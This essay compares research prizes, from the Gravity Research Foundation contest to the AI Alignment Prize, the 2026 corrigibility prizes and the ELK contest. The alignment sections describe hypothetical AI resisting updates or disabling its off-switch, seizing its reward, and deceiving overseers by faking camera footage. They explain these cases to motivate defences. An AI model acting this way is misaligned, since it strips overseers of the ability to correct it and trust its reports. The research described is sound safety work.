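On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, about a hundred more than the attempted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem that Göttingen received in the first year of the Wolfskehl Prize. Readers at Göttingen could assume that every entry was wrong and look for the first mistake. Most of OpenAI's manuscripts are probably right, so mathematicians have to work out which ones matter and what is new in them. That takes more skill than finding a mistake.

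They also have to find the ones that are wrong. *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error. The model had used +1 where the paper's conventions required −1, and two other papers relied on the same construction. The article also reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean code. OpenAI warns that results without such code may contain errors.

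The mathematician Terence Tao describes this as a shift from scarce proofs to abundant ones, and warns that people's ability to check and understand them may not keep up. Justin Solomon of MIT said on a podcast that he gave up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages.

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians "navigate the rapid rise of artificial intelligence". This is more than twice the $7 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute set aside for its seven problems. OpenAI promised $5 million. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) connects this pledge with mathematicians' anger at the company. 凤凰网 puts Anthropic's share at $5 million as well, in a mix of money, computing power and access to Claude.

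Mathematicians send proposals to the foundation, and the programme's grants will pay for workshops, conferences and other activities where they can assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). A prize would be hard to design for this purpose. A sponsor can define a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exactly, and a computer can now check it in half an hour, but there is no such test for a good explanation of that proof, so a panel would have to choose the winner.

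## The Gravity Research Foundation's essay contest

The Gravity Research Foundation has run an annual essay contest in the United States since 1949. It first asked how to shield things from gravity, which physicists thought impossible. In 1953 it gave its top prize to a writer who dismissed the idea and asked for money for basic research instead. Theorem prizes do not normally reward someone for showing that the question was the wrong one. The essay led indirectly to one of the most important conferences in the history of gravitational physics.

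### Babson's question

Roger Babson, a financial adviser in Massachusetts, believed he had learned from Newton's laws how to forecast the stock market. His sister drowned when he was a boy and his grandson drowned in 1947, and he blamed gravity for both deaths. His friend Thomas Edison had told him that some alloy would probably be found to insulate against gravity. According to the Gravity Research Foundation's history of its founding, Babson's associate George Rideout suggested offering awards for the best ideas.

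The contest asked for 2,000-word essays on the possibility of discovering "some partial insulator, reflector or absorber of gravity waves" (Rickles 2011, *The Chapel Hill Conference in Context*). The first announcement also invited suggestions for a substance that would give off heat when gravity rearranged it.

Babson thought of gravity as if it worked like electricity. A metal box can screen out an electric field because metal contains positive and negative charges, which move until their own field cancels the one from outside. Mass comes in only one kind and always attracts, so a slab of any material placed under a person's feet adds its own pull to the earth's. Since Einstein published general relativity in 1915, physicists have also described gravity as a curvature of space and time, not as radiation that the right alloy could stop.

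A gravity screen would also seem to provide free energy. If half of an upright wheel were over the screen, the other half would be heavier, and the wheel would turn forever unless pushing the rim across the screen's edge used as much energy as the wheel gained. Babson saw this as an attraction and thought generating power would be the most important use.

The first contest drew 88 papers. Time's *The Trouble with Gravity* describes how a Boston businessman advised Babson to have a professor look them over because that would "take the smell off it". Howard Stearns, who taught physics at Simmons College, reviewed them. The first prize of $1,000 (about $13,000 in today's money) went to David Wittry, an undergraduate at the University of Wisconsin. Klotz (2016) explains in *Roger Babson & the Gravity Research Foundation History* that Wittry looked for signs that one body can screen another from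 gravity and found none, which was evidence against Babson's own idea. If the earth could block the sun's pull, for example, the moon would move slightly away from the earth during every lunar eclipse.

### DeWitt's essay and the institute at Chapel Hill

Bryce DeWitt had written his doctoral thesis at Harvard on quantum gravity, the attempt to describe gravity with the quantum theory physicists use for the other forces. Few people cared about the subject. In *Quantum Gravity, Yesterday and Today* (DeWitt 2008), a talk found among his papers after his death, he recalls that in the mid-1950s the editor of the *Physical Review* planned to stop accepting papers on gravitation, until John Wheeler of Princeton intervened. DeWitt had taken a job at the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore because, according to a University of Texas biography, years abroad had kept him out of the academic job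 market.

DeWitt wrote his 1953 essay in one evening and later called the prize "the quickest $1000 I ever earned". The rules required entrants to discuss anti-gravity, and Rickles (2021) notes in *Behind the scenes of the 1957 Chapel Hill Conference* that DeWitt did so only to debunk it. But DeWitt also suggested that quantum gravity might one day widen the physical possibilities. He argued that progress was slow because nobody funded the work, and that the field would need "external stimuli" to attract young physicists.

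Rideout sent the essay to wealthy and well-connected people who hoped for anti-gravity. One was Agnew Bahnson, who owned an air-conditioning company in North Carolina and later wrote a novel about engineers who build a flying saucer. DeWitt thought Bahnson was a crank and ignored his first approach. Wheeler persuaded DeWitt to reconsider, and Bahnson offered DeWitt a research post at the University of North Carolina in Chapel Hill with no teaching or administrative duties. Bahnson set up the Institute of Field Physics there in September 1955, headed by DeWitt and his wife, the mathematical physicist Cécile DeWitt-Morette.

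The contest had made the subject look well funded but also foolish. The science writer Martin Gardner called the foundation "perhaps the most useless scientific project of the twentieth century". Wheeler therefore insisted that every statement from the institute carry a disclaimer denying any connection with anti-gravity research. Bahnson agreed and kept funding the institute while pursuing his own anti-gravity experiments.

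In January 1957 the institute held a conference at Chapel Hill on the role of gravitation in physics. Physicists had long disagreed about whether gravitational waves were real or only a product of the coordinates used to describe them. Richard Feynman argued at the conference that a passing wave would slide beads along a sticky rod and that the friction would heat the rod, so the wave must carry energy. Joseph Weber, who also attended, went on to build the first detectors.

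### How much of the revival the money caused

Research on general relativity stagnated for about thirty years after the first excitement, then gradually revived in the decades after the Second World War. Rickles's 2021 paper condenses *The Price of Gravity* (2018), a study of private patronage that he wrote with the historian David Kaiser. He concludes that research on gravity "would have been set back by decades" without the wealthy enthusiasts, the ignorance about gravity that led them to give money, and the postwar prestige of physics.

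There is good evidence that private money started the institute, but it is harder to believe that the work would have been delayed by decades without it. The conference cost Bahnson's institute almost nothing, because Cécile DeWitt-Morette raised nearly all the money elsewhere, writing 52 letters in two weeks. The Air Force gave $5,000 and flew in physicists from abroad, and the National Science Foundation also helped. DeWitt wrote that the Air Force supported his research on quantum gravity and the visiting researchers he invited, including Peter Higgs. That support stopped in 1966, when the military realised it would not get "magical results".

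One could argue that the Air Force might never have paid if Bahnson had not first created a respectable institute to fund. In his 2011 account, Rickles was unsure how much the institute had influenced the Air Force and how much the Cold War and the early space race had. The aircraft manufacturer Glenn L. Martin was also setting up a research institute and tried to recruit DeWitt, partly because he had won the essay prize. Military and industrial interest in gravity therefore had several sources, though the contest contributed to more than one of them.

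Other physicists were already returning to the subject. In 1955 a conference in Bern brought together specialists in relativity without help from Babson or Bahnson. That December, DeWitt counted seven academic institutions with research projects on gravitation, including his own, and Wheeler was teaching general relativity at Princeton. Blum, Lalli and Renn (2016), in *The renaissance of General Relativity*, describe the field's gradual return to the mainstream after the war. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957–1967* (2017) emphasises advances in technology, which did not come from essay contests, as well as chance.

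Feynman's work on quantum gravity shows how hard it is to assign credit. DeWitt believed that Feynman began thinking about it after attending the Chapel Hill conference, but Rickles thinks Feynman was already investigating it by 1955. Most plausibly, the patrons brought the American part of the revival forward by a few years and gave Chapel Hill a larger role in it.

The prize itself produced only one evening's work by DeWitt, who had been studying the problem since 1948. Its value was in advertising his appeal for funds to people who could answer it. As with Harrison's sea clocks, regular support probably did more for the research than the prize. DeWitt worked on gravity for the rest of his career. By the end of 1965 he had worked out general rules for quantum calculations that Feynman had managed only in the simplest case, and his 1967 papers included an equation, now named after him and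 Wheeler, for the quantum state of the whole universe. In 1973 he and his wife led an expedition to Mauritania to test general relativity during a solar eclipse, as the University of Texas at Austin (2004) recalled when he received the Einstein Prize.

### A broader question

Scientists responded to the first announcement with what the foundation called "a resounding lack of enthusiasm". Rideout eventually persuaded Babson that anyone who fully understood gravity would also understand its possible uses, so the contest could simply ask for essays on the theory, applications or effects of gravity.

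Accounts differ on when this happened. The foundation says the change came "almost from the beginning", while Popular Science's *How One Man Waged War Against Gravity* puts it in 1971, four years after Babson's death. But 1971 is too late, because Physics Today's *Gravity Awards* (1964) already advertised prizes for essays "on gravity" without mentioning shields. The old question still had some influence for several years after DeWitt's essay, and in 1956 Frederik Belinfante won with a paper on gravitational absorbers and shields.

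DeWitt's win did more than the wording of the contest to attract good physicists, who had mostly avoided entering until then. In 1954 the judges gave first prize to Richard Arnowitt and Stanley Deser, two young researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, for an essay suggesting that gravity could be converted into nuclear energy. Rickles calls the essay a hoax and says the two had not expected to win. Their supervisor, Robert Oppenheimer, was annoyed, but the essay impressed potential funders in industry and the armed forces.

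Babson never gave up on gravity shields. In the 1960s his foundation gave 13 colleges money and stone monuments, some with inscriptions for students about the blessings a gravity insulator would bring. Tufts University eventually used its grant to set up an institute of cosmology, whose research topics include a state of empty space with repulsive gravity. One manufacturer had hoped to use anti-gravity in shoe soles. General relativity allows the kind of anti-gravity studied at Tufts, but offers no way to make such a product.

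### How the judges choose, and whom

The contest still takes place every year. The Gravity Research Foundation's *2026 Awards for Essays on Gravitation* offers $4,000 for the best essay and from $700 down to $400 for the next four. After inflation, the top prize is worth less than a third of what Wittry won. Entries can be up to ten double-spaced pages long and need not contain original research. The awards go to the "best and most well-written essays", the judges' decision is final, and entrants receive no comments. A physics journal publishes the five winning essays and invites honourable-mention entrants to submit theirs for possible publication.

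The judges choose winners at their own discretion, and outsiders can check very little of the process. Authors put their names on the title page, and the rules do not mention hiding them from the judges, whereas the eighteenth-century academies used mottoes and sealed envelopes to conceal names. Klotz, a physicist who entered in 2015 and won nothing, complained that he could not find out how many people had competed, so he might have come 36th out of 40 or 99th out of 100. That year's winner, Gerard 't Hooft, already had a Nobel Prize.

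Established physicists often win. Frank Wilczek, another Nobel laureate, shared three of the 15 first awards from 2011 to 2025. Samir Mathur of Ohio State University won in 2021, came second in 2024 and shared fourth place in 2026. The Gravity Research Foundation's *The trustees are pleased to announce the Awards for Essays for 2026* (2026) lists that year's first award, which went to three physicists at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay for an essay on detecting black holes left over from the early universe. It also lists 40 honourable mentions, three of which went to essays by earlier first-award winners or by teams that included one.

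The contest used to be better at recognizing researchers early in their careers. Physics Today's *Gravity prizes* (1965) reports that the second award that year went to Stephen Hawking, then a 23-year-old doctoral student, and the third to Joseph Silk, who was 22 and became a leading cosmologist. The science writer John Gribbin was 24 when he shared a win, according to Physics World. But well-known scientists also won in those years. Freeman Dyson took fourth place and $150 in 1962, according to Physics Today's *Essay Awards* (1962).

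Hawking and Silk were new to the profession, but they were already studying at Cambridge and Harvard. Apart from Wittry, few of the prominent winners seem to be people a university physics department would have overlooked. The format may be part of the reason, because an expert can turn existing ideas into ten pages in a few days and loses little if the essay doesn't win, while a newcomer has to learn the subject first. The prize also rewards good writing about gravity without requiring originality, which favours people who have thought about the subject for decades.

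Steve Carlip, who won in 2007, told Popular Science that the contest encourages specialists to give a broader view of their research. George Rideout Jr., who succeeded his father as president of the Gravity Research Foundation, said that many entrants would never have written down their thoughts without it, although his claim rests on what contestants tell him as the person who runs the contest. The foundation is offering five awards again in 2027 and still expects that "beneficial uses will ensue".

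### Letting the entrants rate each other

The Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) funds research on basic questions that more cautious agencies tend to pass over, and runs themed essay contests. The third contest's theme was whether reality is digital or analogue. Scientific American's *Is reality digital or analog?* compares these contests with the gravity awards and suggests that most entrants benefit mainly from the chance to play with an idea in a way a journal paper would not allow.

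The institute also divides the judging among several groups. The rules for its latest contest (FQxI, 2025) required at least two expert readers to score each eligible essay from 1 to 10. The institute's members and the other contestants could also rate the essays until the start of December. Expert judges then had more than five weeks for their own evaluation. The institute kept the names of entrants and commentators hidden until it announced the prizes.

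Readers who have just written on the same question can often spot a weak argument, and an author learns something even from a losing entry. People outside academia have valued the contests because they can publish speculative ideas there and get comments that no leading journal would give them.

The weakness is that contestants rate their rivals. If ten people read an essay and all think it deserves an 8, one who gives it a 1 instead lowers its average to 7.3, which could drop it several places. Two contestants can also agree to give each other a 10. Hiding names makes such deals harder to arrange, and the expert panel can correct some of the damage afterwards.

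Ratings by contestants also depend on who enters. If many contestants hold unorthodox theories, they may be generous to essays that specialists would reject at once, or they may dislike every theory but their own. An expert panel guards against undue generosity, but it reintroduces the specialists' preferences, which an unorthodox entrant may have hoped to avoid.

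## The AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2018 and the corrigibility prizes of 2026

The AI Alignment Prize drew more than 40 entries in its first two months, and its organisers tripled the prize money. They closed it a year later, after a round nearly three times as long brought in only ten entries. During that year, organisers and entrants argued in public about whether a prize should pay for work the winners would have done anyway.

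### An open topic and three judges

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI alignment took place. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, funded it. The organisers asked for "technical, philosophical and strategic ideas for AI alignment" published during the round, and blog posts counted as much as papers. They chose the work they thought best, since they had set no specific problem or test.

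| Round | Open | Entries | Awards | Total paid | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Scott Garrabrant, $5,000 |
| 2 | Jan–Apr 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, $5,000 |
| 3 | Apr–Jun 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | Vanessa Kosoy, $7,500 |
| 4 | Jul–Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | Alexander Turner, $7,500; Abram Demski and Garrabrant, $7,500 |

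The total is $60,000, although LessWrong's page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* puts it at $50,000. The 17 awards went to 14 people. Garrabrant and Kosoy each won three times and Turner twice, and the three together received more than half the money. Most winners worked at research institutes, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The organisers listed John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Alex Zhu, who won in the first two rounds, as unaffiliated.

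The judges gave their reasons in a sentence or two. In their first *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) explained that they gave Maxwell $2,000 because they found the philosophical ideas around his proposal intriguing, even though they "aren't fans" of the proposal overall. They refused to publish a list of all the entries because they thought much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. Many people had posted their entries in the comments, so an outsider could find some of the losing work, but not all.

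Readers' votes might not have been an improvement. When Garrabrant entered four posts in the second round, he noted that the forum's readers had ranked them in exactly the reverse of his own order. He asked the judges to decide which to count, and they accepted all four.

Garrabrant had won the first round with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post about why a measure stops working once people pursue it in place of the real goal. It distinguishes four causes, all of which could affect a school that selects pupils by exam results. The top scorers owe their marks partly to luck. The usual link between marks and ability may not hold at very high scores. Coaching pupils for the exam raises their marks without making them abler, and some pupils cheat. David Manheim and Garrabrant later turned the post into a more formal paper.

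### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy won the third round with an essay that set out a research programme. In his introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI*, Will Petillo explains that words such as "goal" and "understanding" let everyone join the discussion but are so imprecise that disagreements become clashes of intuition. Kosoy wants to solve this problem by replacing such words with quantities from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a program can learn from experience and how quickly.

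The main quantity is regret. Suppose an agent enters an environment μ without knowing which of many possible environments it is. Let *V*\*(μ) be the average reward that the best strategy for μ would earn, and *V*(μ) the average that the agent earns. Its regret is *V*\*(μ) − *V*(μ). The agent can learn a class of environments if its regret shrinks towards zero in every one of them as it plans over longer and longer periods. Proving an upper limit on regret gives a guarantee about the agent's behaviour without testing it in every situation.

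Such guarantees fail when a single mistake is irreversible. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the right door to a reward of 0. In another, the rewards are swapped. An agent that picks the left door with probability *q* has a regret of 1 − *q* in the first world and *q* in the second. These add up to 1, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of the worlds, however long it has to learn. Kosoy calls such mistakes traps. Any realistic environment contains them, and an AI that seized control of its own reward or killed its operators would have fallen into one.

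Kosoy's solution, which won $2,000 in the first round, lets the agent hand a decision to an adviser, such as a human, when it cannot rule out a trap. If it does this 1,000 times in a million steps, and every consultation wastes a whole step's reward, the average loss is only 0.001. The agent gradually learns which actions are safe and asks less often. The proof requires an adviser that never walks into a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The result is interesting for alignment because the adviser does not have to be as capable as the agent.

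People do fall into traps, however, and mathematicians can prove such limits only for environments far simpler than the world. No one has comparable proofs for the large neural networks that companies now build. Kosoy is betting that theory can catch up. The essay matters mainly because it explained why Kosoy had chosen these problems, which a reader could hardly have worked out from the theorems alone.

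### Turner's attainable utility preservation

Turner, a doctoral student in Oregon, worked on side effects. Someone who asks a robot for coffee does not want it to knock over a vase on the way, but will not think to mention the vase or the many other things it should leave alone. Turner's first idea was a whitelist of the kinds of change the robot may cause. Demski pointed out what he considered its worst failing, which Turner calls clinginess. A robot that tries to prevent every unlisted change may also stop people from making changes of their own.

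Attainable utility preservation avoids the list. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which need not be anything people care about and can even be random. The agent does not pursue them. It only estimates how well it *could* achieve each one, and pays a penalty when an action changes that estimate. In symbols, the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · average of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

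where *R* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, ∅ means doing nothing, and *Qᵢ* is how well the agent could achieve extra goal *i* afterwards. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for going straight through the vase, which is quicker, and 0.9 for going round it. Breaking the vase lowers the robot's prospects for one of three extra goals by 0.6 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the average change is 0.2. With λ set to 1, the direct route is worth 0.8, so the robot goes round.

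The formula penalizes gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. An agent that takes over more computers gets a large penalty because it becomes better at almost any goal. So does an agent that disables its off-switch, because it can then achieve far more than if it had done nothing and the operators had switched it off. The method also deals with clinginess, since it compares acting with not acting and doesn't penalize the agent for changes that other people make. In small simulated worlds built to test AI safety, Turner's agents mostly avoided damage without being told what counted as damage.

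The best-known objection came from Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who had won third prize in the second round. He pointed out that an agent could build a second agent to do the damage while keeping its own abilities about where they would otherwise have been. Choosing λ is also awkward, since too high a value produces a robot that does nothing. Still, the idea was new, and it grew out of a public exchange that lasted for most of the time the prize ran. Turner won $2,500 in the third round for whitelisting and a post on clinginess, and $7,500 in the fourth for the new method.

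### Should a prize pay for work already under way?

The second round's top award went to Everitt and Hutter, whom Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) praised for a detailed and rigorous account of how a learning system's goals can go wrong. One reader objected that the paper was 67 pages long and had plainly been in the works already, and asked why it should be rewarded if the prize existed to bring about work that would not otherwise have happened.

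Christiano gave two answers. He wanted a world in which people who do good alignment research have plenty of money, and refusing to pay Everitt and Hutter would only have left the money with him. He also thought that a rule favouring work caused by the prize would make everyone pretend the prize had prompted their work, and it would become very hard to find out when it really had.

His second answer is better. Only the authors know what they would have written without a prize, and a rule that depended on this would reward them for misreporting it. His first answer is an argument for supporting researchers, which a grant can do without asking dozens of other people to write entries that earn nothing. When asked to suggest a rule that would exclude papers like this one, the critic declined because people would game any explicit rule, a problem that Garrabrant's taxonomy had just won a prize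 for describing.

Some winners said the prize had changed what they did. Garrabrant had left *Goodhart Taxonomy* one-fifth written in a drafts folder for months and thought he would probably never have finished it without the prize. He said that finishing it started him writing in public, which led to his later posts. Kosoy thought the essay on the learning-theoretic agenda would probably not have existed without the prize, or would have come much later, because Kosoy disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems but felt the contest was a suitable place for an exception.

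These are the winners' own reports, but they are specific and agree with each other. Both researchers wrote down ideas they already had, in a form other people could use, rather than taking up a new subject for the money. Similarly, Poincaré added proofs that he would have left out if Mittag-Leffler had not kept asking.

The prize also reached a few newcomers. After the first results, one reader reported putting real effort into alignment for the first time, and guessed that the reason was the message that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs, rather than the money or the feedback. An organiser personally invited another reader to enter. That reader promised to hurry, but submitted nothing after reading some philosophy of language and finding it unhelpful.

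### Why people stopped entering

Entries declined more steeply than the table suggests, because the rounds differed in length. The organisers received about 21 entries a month in the first round, 15 in the second, 5 in the third and fewer than 2 in the fourth. When Mowshowitz and Slepnev's last *Announcement* ended the prize in early 2019, readers asked what had gone wrong. The discussion that followed is the most candid record of any of these contests.

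A member of the team that runs LessWrong said that every winner seemed to have already been working on alignment full time or to have had financial support that left time for it. The commenter had not entered, because a winning entry looked like a month's work. Turner corrected the claim, saying he had developed whitelisting in his spare time, at 5 to 10 hours a week for a few months, while researching the computational design of molecules and finishing his coursework. The main idea came to him within an hour of reading about the problem. The post on clinginess took him about 13 hours, five of them on a flight.

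Turner's account shows that someone working part-time could win, but not that the prize caused his work. He wrote the whitelisting paper for an application to a research centre at Berkeley and extended it for a statistics course.

Other commenters described how people lost heart or interest. One thought that about 30 people had tried early on and then become discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. This commenter had felt the same way in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only motive. Another stopped bothering because the winners were mostly established people who would have done the work anyway. A third considered writing something extra for the money but never did.

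Slepnev attributed the early enthusiasm to novelty. He thought the prize offered too little money and prestige, but doubted that more money alone would help, since nobody does good research for a chance of $5,000 and a much larger sum would mostly attract bad entries. One reader objected that the number of entries should stabilise, because fewer rivals give each entrant a better chance. Slepnev replied that a contest with few entries loses prestige, so even fewer people enter the next one. Settling this would take two years of data, and there was only one, but the monthly figures fit Slepnev's account better.

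Talking to Turner and others persuaded Slepnev that a prize for the best work was the wrong way to bring people into the field. He wrote that beginners need "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", perhaps a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Other commenters doubted that money could buy much mentoring, because the senior researchers who could mentor were already short of time. Kosoy offered about four hours a week.

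### The case for staying longer

One commenter disputed the view that the prize had failed, arguing that its purpose was to change what people expected. The commenter agreed that paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway, taken by itself, wastes money. But if a few researchers produce most of the valuable results, they will win the early prizes until other talented people notice that the money keeps coming and spend the time needed to catch up, which could easily be more than a year. Expecting important new work from outsiders within six months, the commenter argued, means assuming both that alignment is fairly easy and that many people are good at it.

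The commenter therefore wanted sponsors to commit to a series of prizes in advance, so that someone could spend six months on an idea and know there would still be a prize to enter. Mowshowitz and Slepnev had announced their rounds one at a time, and the prize ended while at least two people still hoped to enter. One had missed the last deadline and was preparing an entry for the next round. The other, a doctoral student, had hoped to have more to submit later. The commenter granted that committing in advance costs a lot of money and depends on people trusting the promise.

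Another suggestion was to split the prize in two. One part would honour the best work and make the field more prestigious. The other would run continuously and pay out as soon as a piece of work was good enough, minus any salary or grants the author had already received for it.

Slepnev said that cancelling the prize had been his idea. The main burden was time, and he did not enjoy running a project that was not growing. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons and told readers to pester him if he had not done so within a month, which they did several times. A reader later looked through everything he had posted since and could not find the write-up, which seems never to have appeared. That is a pity, because only the organisers had read all the entries.

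### What the winners did next

Nearly all the winners whose later work is easy to follow stayed with the subject, unsurprisingly, since most were already working on it. Kosoy has continued the prize-winning research agenda ever since. Kosoy's LessWrong profile lists positions at two research organisations, a doctorate in progress on the same topic at the Technion, and two papers in 2025. Early that year Kosoy also asked who would be interested in a mentoring programme for the agenda, six years after making the offer in the closing discussion.

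Turner tested attainable utility preservation in more complicated simulations, then proved theorems about when agents tend to seek power, a question the method's penalty had raised. He later joined Google DeepMind and turned to steering language models by altering their internal activity. Garrabrant stayed at MIRI and developed new mathematics for describing agents and causes. Demski, who won with him for *Embedded Agency*, a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about, also continued this line of research.

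Some winners took up each other's ideas. Tobias Baumann had won $2,000 for proposing that designers give an AI an extra goal that nobody cares about, so that anyone making threats would threaten that goal and do no real harm. Caspar Oesterheld, another first-round winner, went on to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and he and Vincent Conitzer formalized a version of the proposal. Baumann co-founded a research centre on reducing suffering. Everitt, at DeepMind, worked with the fourth-round winner Ryan Carey on using diagrams of cause and effect to predict what an AI system has an incentive to do. Hutter remained a leading theorist of general intelligence.

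Armstrong left Oxford to co-found a company working on alignment. Wei Dai, who had won for arguing that human values may themselves break down in unfamiliar situations, remained an independent writer on the forum. The later careers of the three unaffiliated winners are less well documented, which is unfortunate because a small prize was more likely to change their careers than those of the other winners.

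Christiano returned to contests in 2022 with a far more specific question. Open-ended contests returned in 2026, designed from the start in line with his argument about existing work.

### Max Harms's corrigibility prizes

Max Harms, an alignment researcher who had never given out grants before, manages the Corrigibility Research Fund. Peter McCluskey, a long-standing donor to alignment research, provided the first money after the two talked at a conference. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, houses the fund. In July 2026, Harms awarded $27,000 in retroactive prizes to six researchers, partly to practise the paperwork. He awarded another $48,000 in September, $8,000 more than planned. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, at least $60,000 more is due in mid-December.

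Like the AI Alignment Prize, these awards depend entirely on judgement, but they have only one judge, Harms, who has a well-known position on the subject. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building AI models whose overriding aim is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. A judge with a known position might well favour entrants who share it. Harms has tried to guard against this by inviting arguments for rival definitions and setting aside prize money for a critic.

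One commenter on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* argued that public work on corrigibility is harmful because an obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, making astronomical suffering more likely. Harms thought this outcome would be very bad but less likely than the commenter feared, and suggested safeguards such as a 24-hour delay during which a governing body could block a command. Harms also said in the discussion that a good enough argument against the whole field could win a prize. This is more tolerance than the Danish judges showed Schopenhauer in 1840, though keeping such a promise is harder than making it.

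Harms deliberately excluded well-established thinkers from the awards, whereas the same few people kept winning the earlier prize. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to alter careers, since a few thousand dollars and public praise do more for an unknown researcher than for a famous one. It also means the awards do not simply identify the year's best work, and an outsider cannot tell whether someone is missing because their work was weak or because they were too prominent.

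In other ways the fund resembles what readers had proposed in 2019. It accepts nominations and separates rewards for finished work from money for people starting out. Most grants were meant to be between $5,000 and $35,000, and *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* accepts a good chance that many recipients will not deliver much, because helping outsiders into the field is one of the fund's main purposes. A beginner can get a grant first and a prize later. However, Harms did not adopt the idea of deducting other income, so winners may keep their salaries and grants. The same work can win again in a later year.

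Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes suit problems where people know the target but not how to reach it or who will reach it. Corrigibility fits only half of this description, because researchers also disagree about the target. Harms therefore still has to decide what counts as a result, even though paying afterwards removes the need to predict results.

A retroactive prize can fail to encourage anyone else if people don't know about it. Harms paid the $27,000 in July awards before deciding whether to announce them or wait until September. Another funder advised publishing awards as they were made. By then the fund had received seven emails, three of them about prizes.

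### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson won $14,000, nearly a fifth of what the fund had paid out in prizes by September, for a method called the corrigibility transformation. It starts from the fact that an AI with a partly learned goal will usually achieve that goal better if nobody changes it. The AI therefore has a reason to resist further training, even when the goal is wrong.

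Suppose an agent expects to score 10 by its present goal if the developers leave it alone and 4 if they update it. If it can block the update by giving up 1 point, it will, because it would still score 9. Simply rewarding the agent for accepting updates is risky, because the developers would have to get the amount right. If the reward is too small, the agent still resists, and if it is too large, the agent may provoke updates to collect it.

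Hudson's method lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. The agent predicts *Q*(*a*), how well each action *a* would turn out if it refused the update. If it refuses, it gets whatever follows, which it expects to be *Q*(*a*). If it accepts, it receives *Q*(*a*) plus a tiny bonus, so accepting is always slightly better.

The agent also has no reason to resist the developers in other ways. In the example, its ordinary action has a prediction of 10, because predictions are calculated as if refusing the update would lose nothing. Sabotaging the developers' computers would lose 1 and gain nothing, so the prediction for sabotage is 9. The agent therefore takes the ordinary action, accepts the update and receives slightly more than 10. It acts as it would have if no update had been coming, so the method does not make it worse at its job.

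The agent must care only about its payment for the present step. If it looked further ahead, it might act now to increase its later predictions, or take into account what its updated self would do. The predictions must also be accurate, and the developers can check them only when the agent refuses and the refusal stands. Hudson extends the method to cover new agents that the first one builds, which closes a loophole like the one Armstrong found in Turner's proposal. In two experiments in small grid-like worlds, agents learned such goals and behaved as intended. It is not yet known whether the same training would work on a large language model, whose goals nobody can read off or set directly.

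The result is narrower than what Harms means by corrigibility. An agent with a transformed goal does not resist correction, but it has no particular aim of pointing out its own flaws or keeping people in charge. Harms still paid a large prize for the result, which suggests that the judge's own theory did not decide the awards.

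## The contest on eliciting latent knowledge, 2022

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest paid for proposals even if its researchers could refute them, as long as the refutation required an argument they had not already published. Paul Christiano, who had earlier funded the AI Alignment Prize, ran the centre with one other researcher, Mark Xu. They could list objections that a solution would have to withstand, even though they could not describe the solution in advance.

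### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks and traps. People can watch the inside through a camera, but the system's plans are too complicated for them to follow.

The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. One way to get such a video is to let a robber take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must have represented the screen somewhere in its calculations, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. That information is the latent knowledge, and people judging the video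 never see it. Adding cameras would help only until the system found a plan that looked good on all of them.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

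Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. The two give the same answers in the easy cases. When a good enough screen hides the theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. If the people labelling the training cases make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

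ELK is the problem of making sure that training produces the translator. Favouring simpler reporters would help only if translating is simpler than imitating a person's reasoning. It ought to be when the translator just has to look up a fact. But Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that if the predictor tracks every atom separately, a translator has to work out which atoms make up the diamond, and imitating a person may be simpler.

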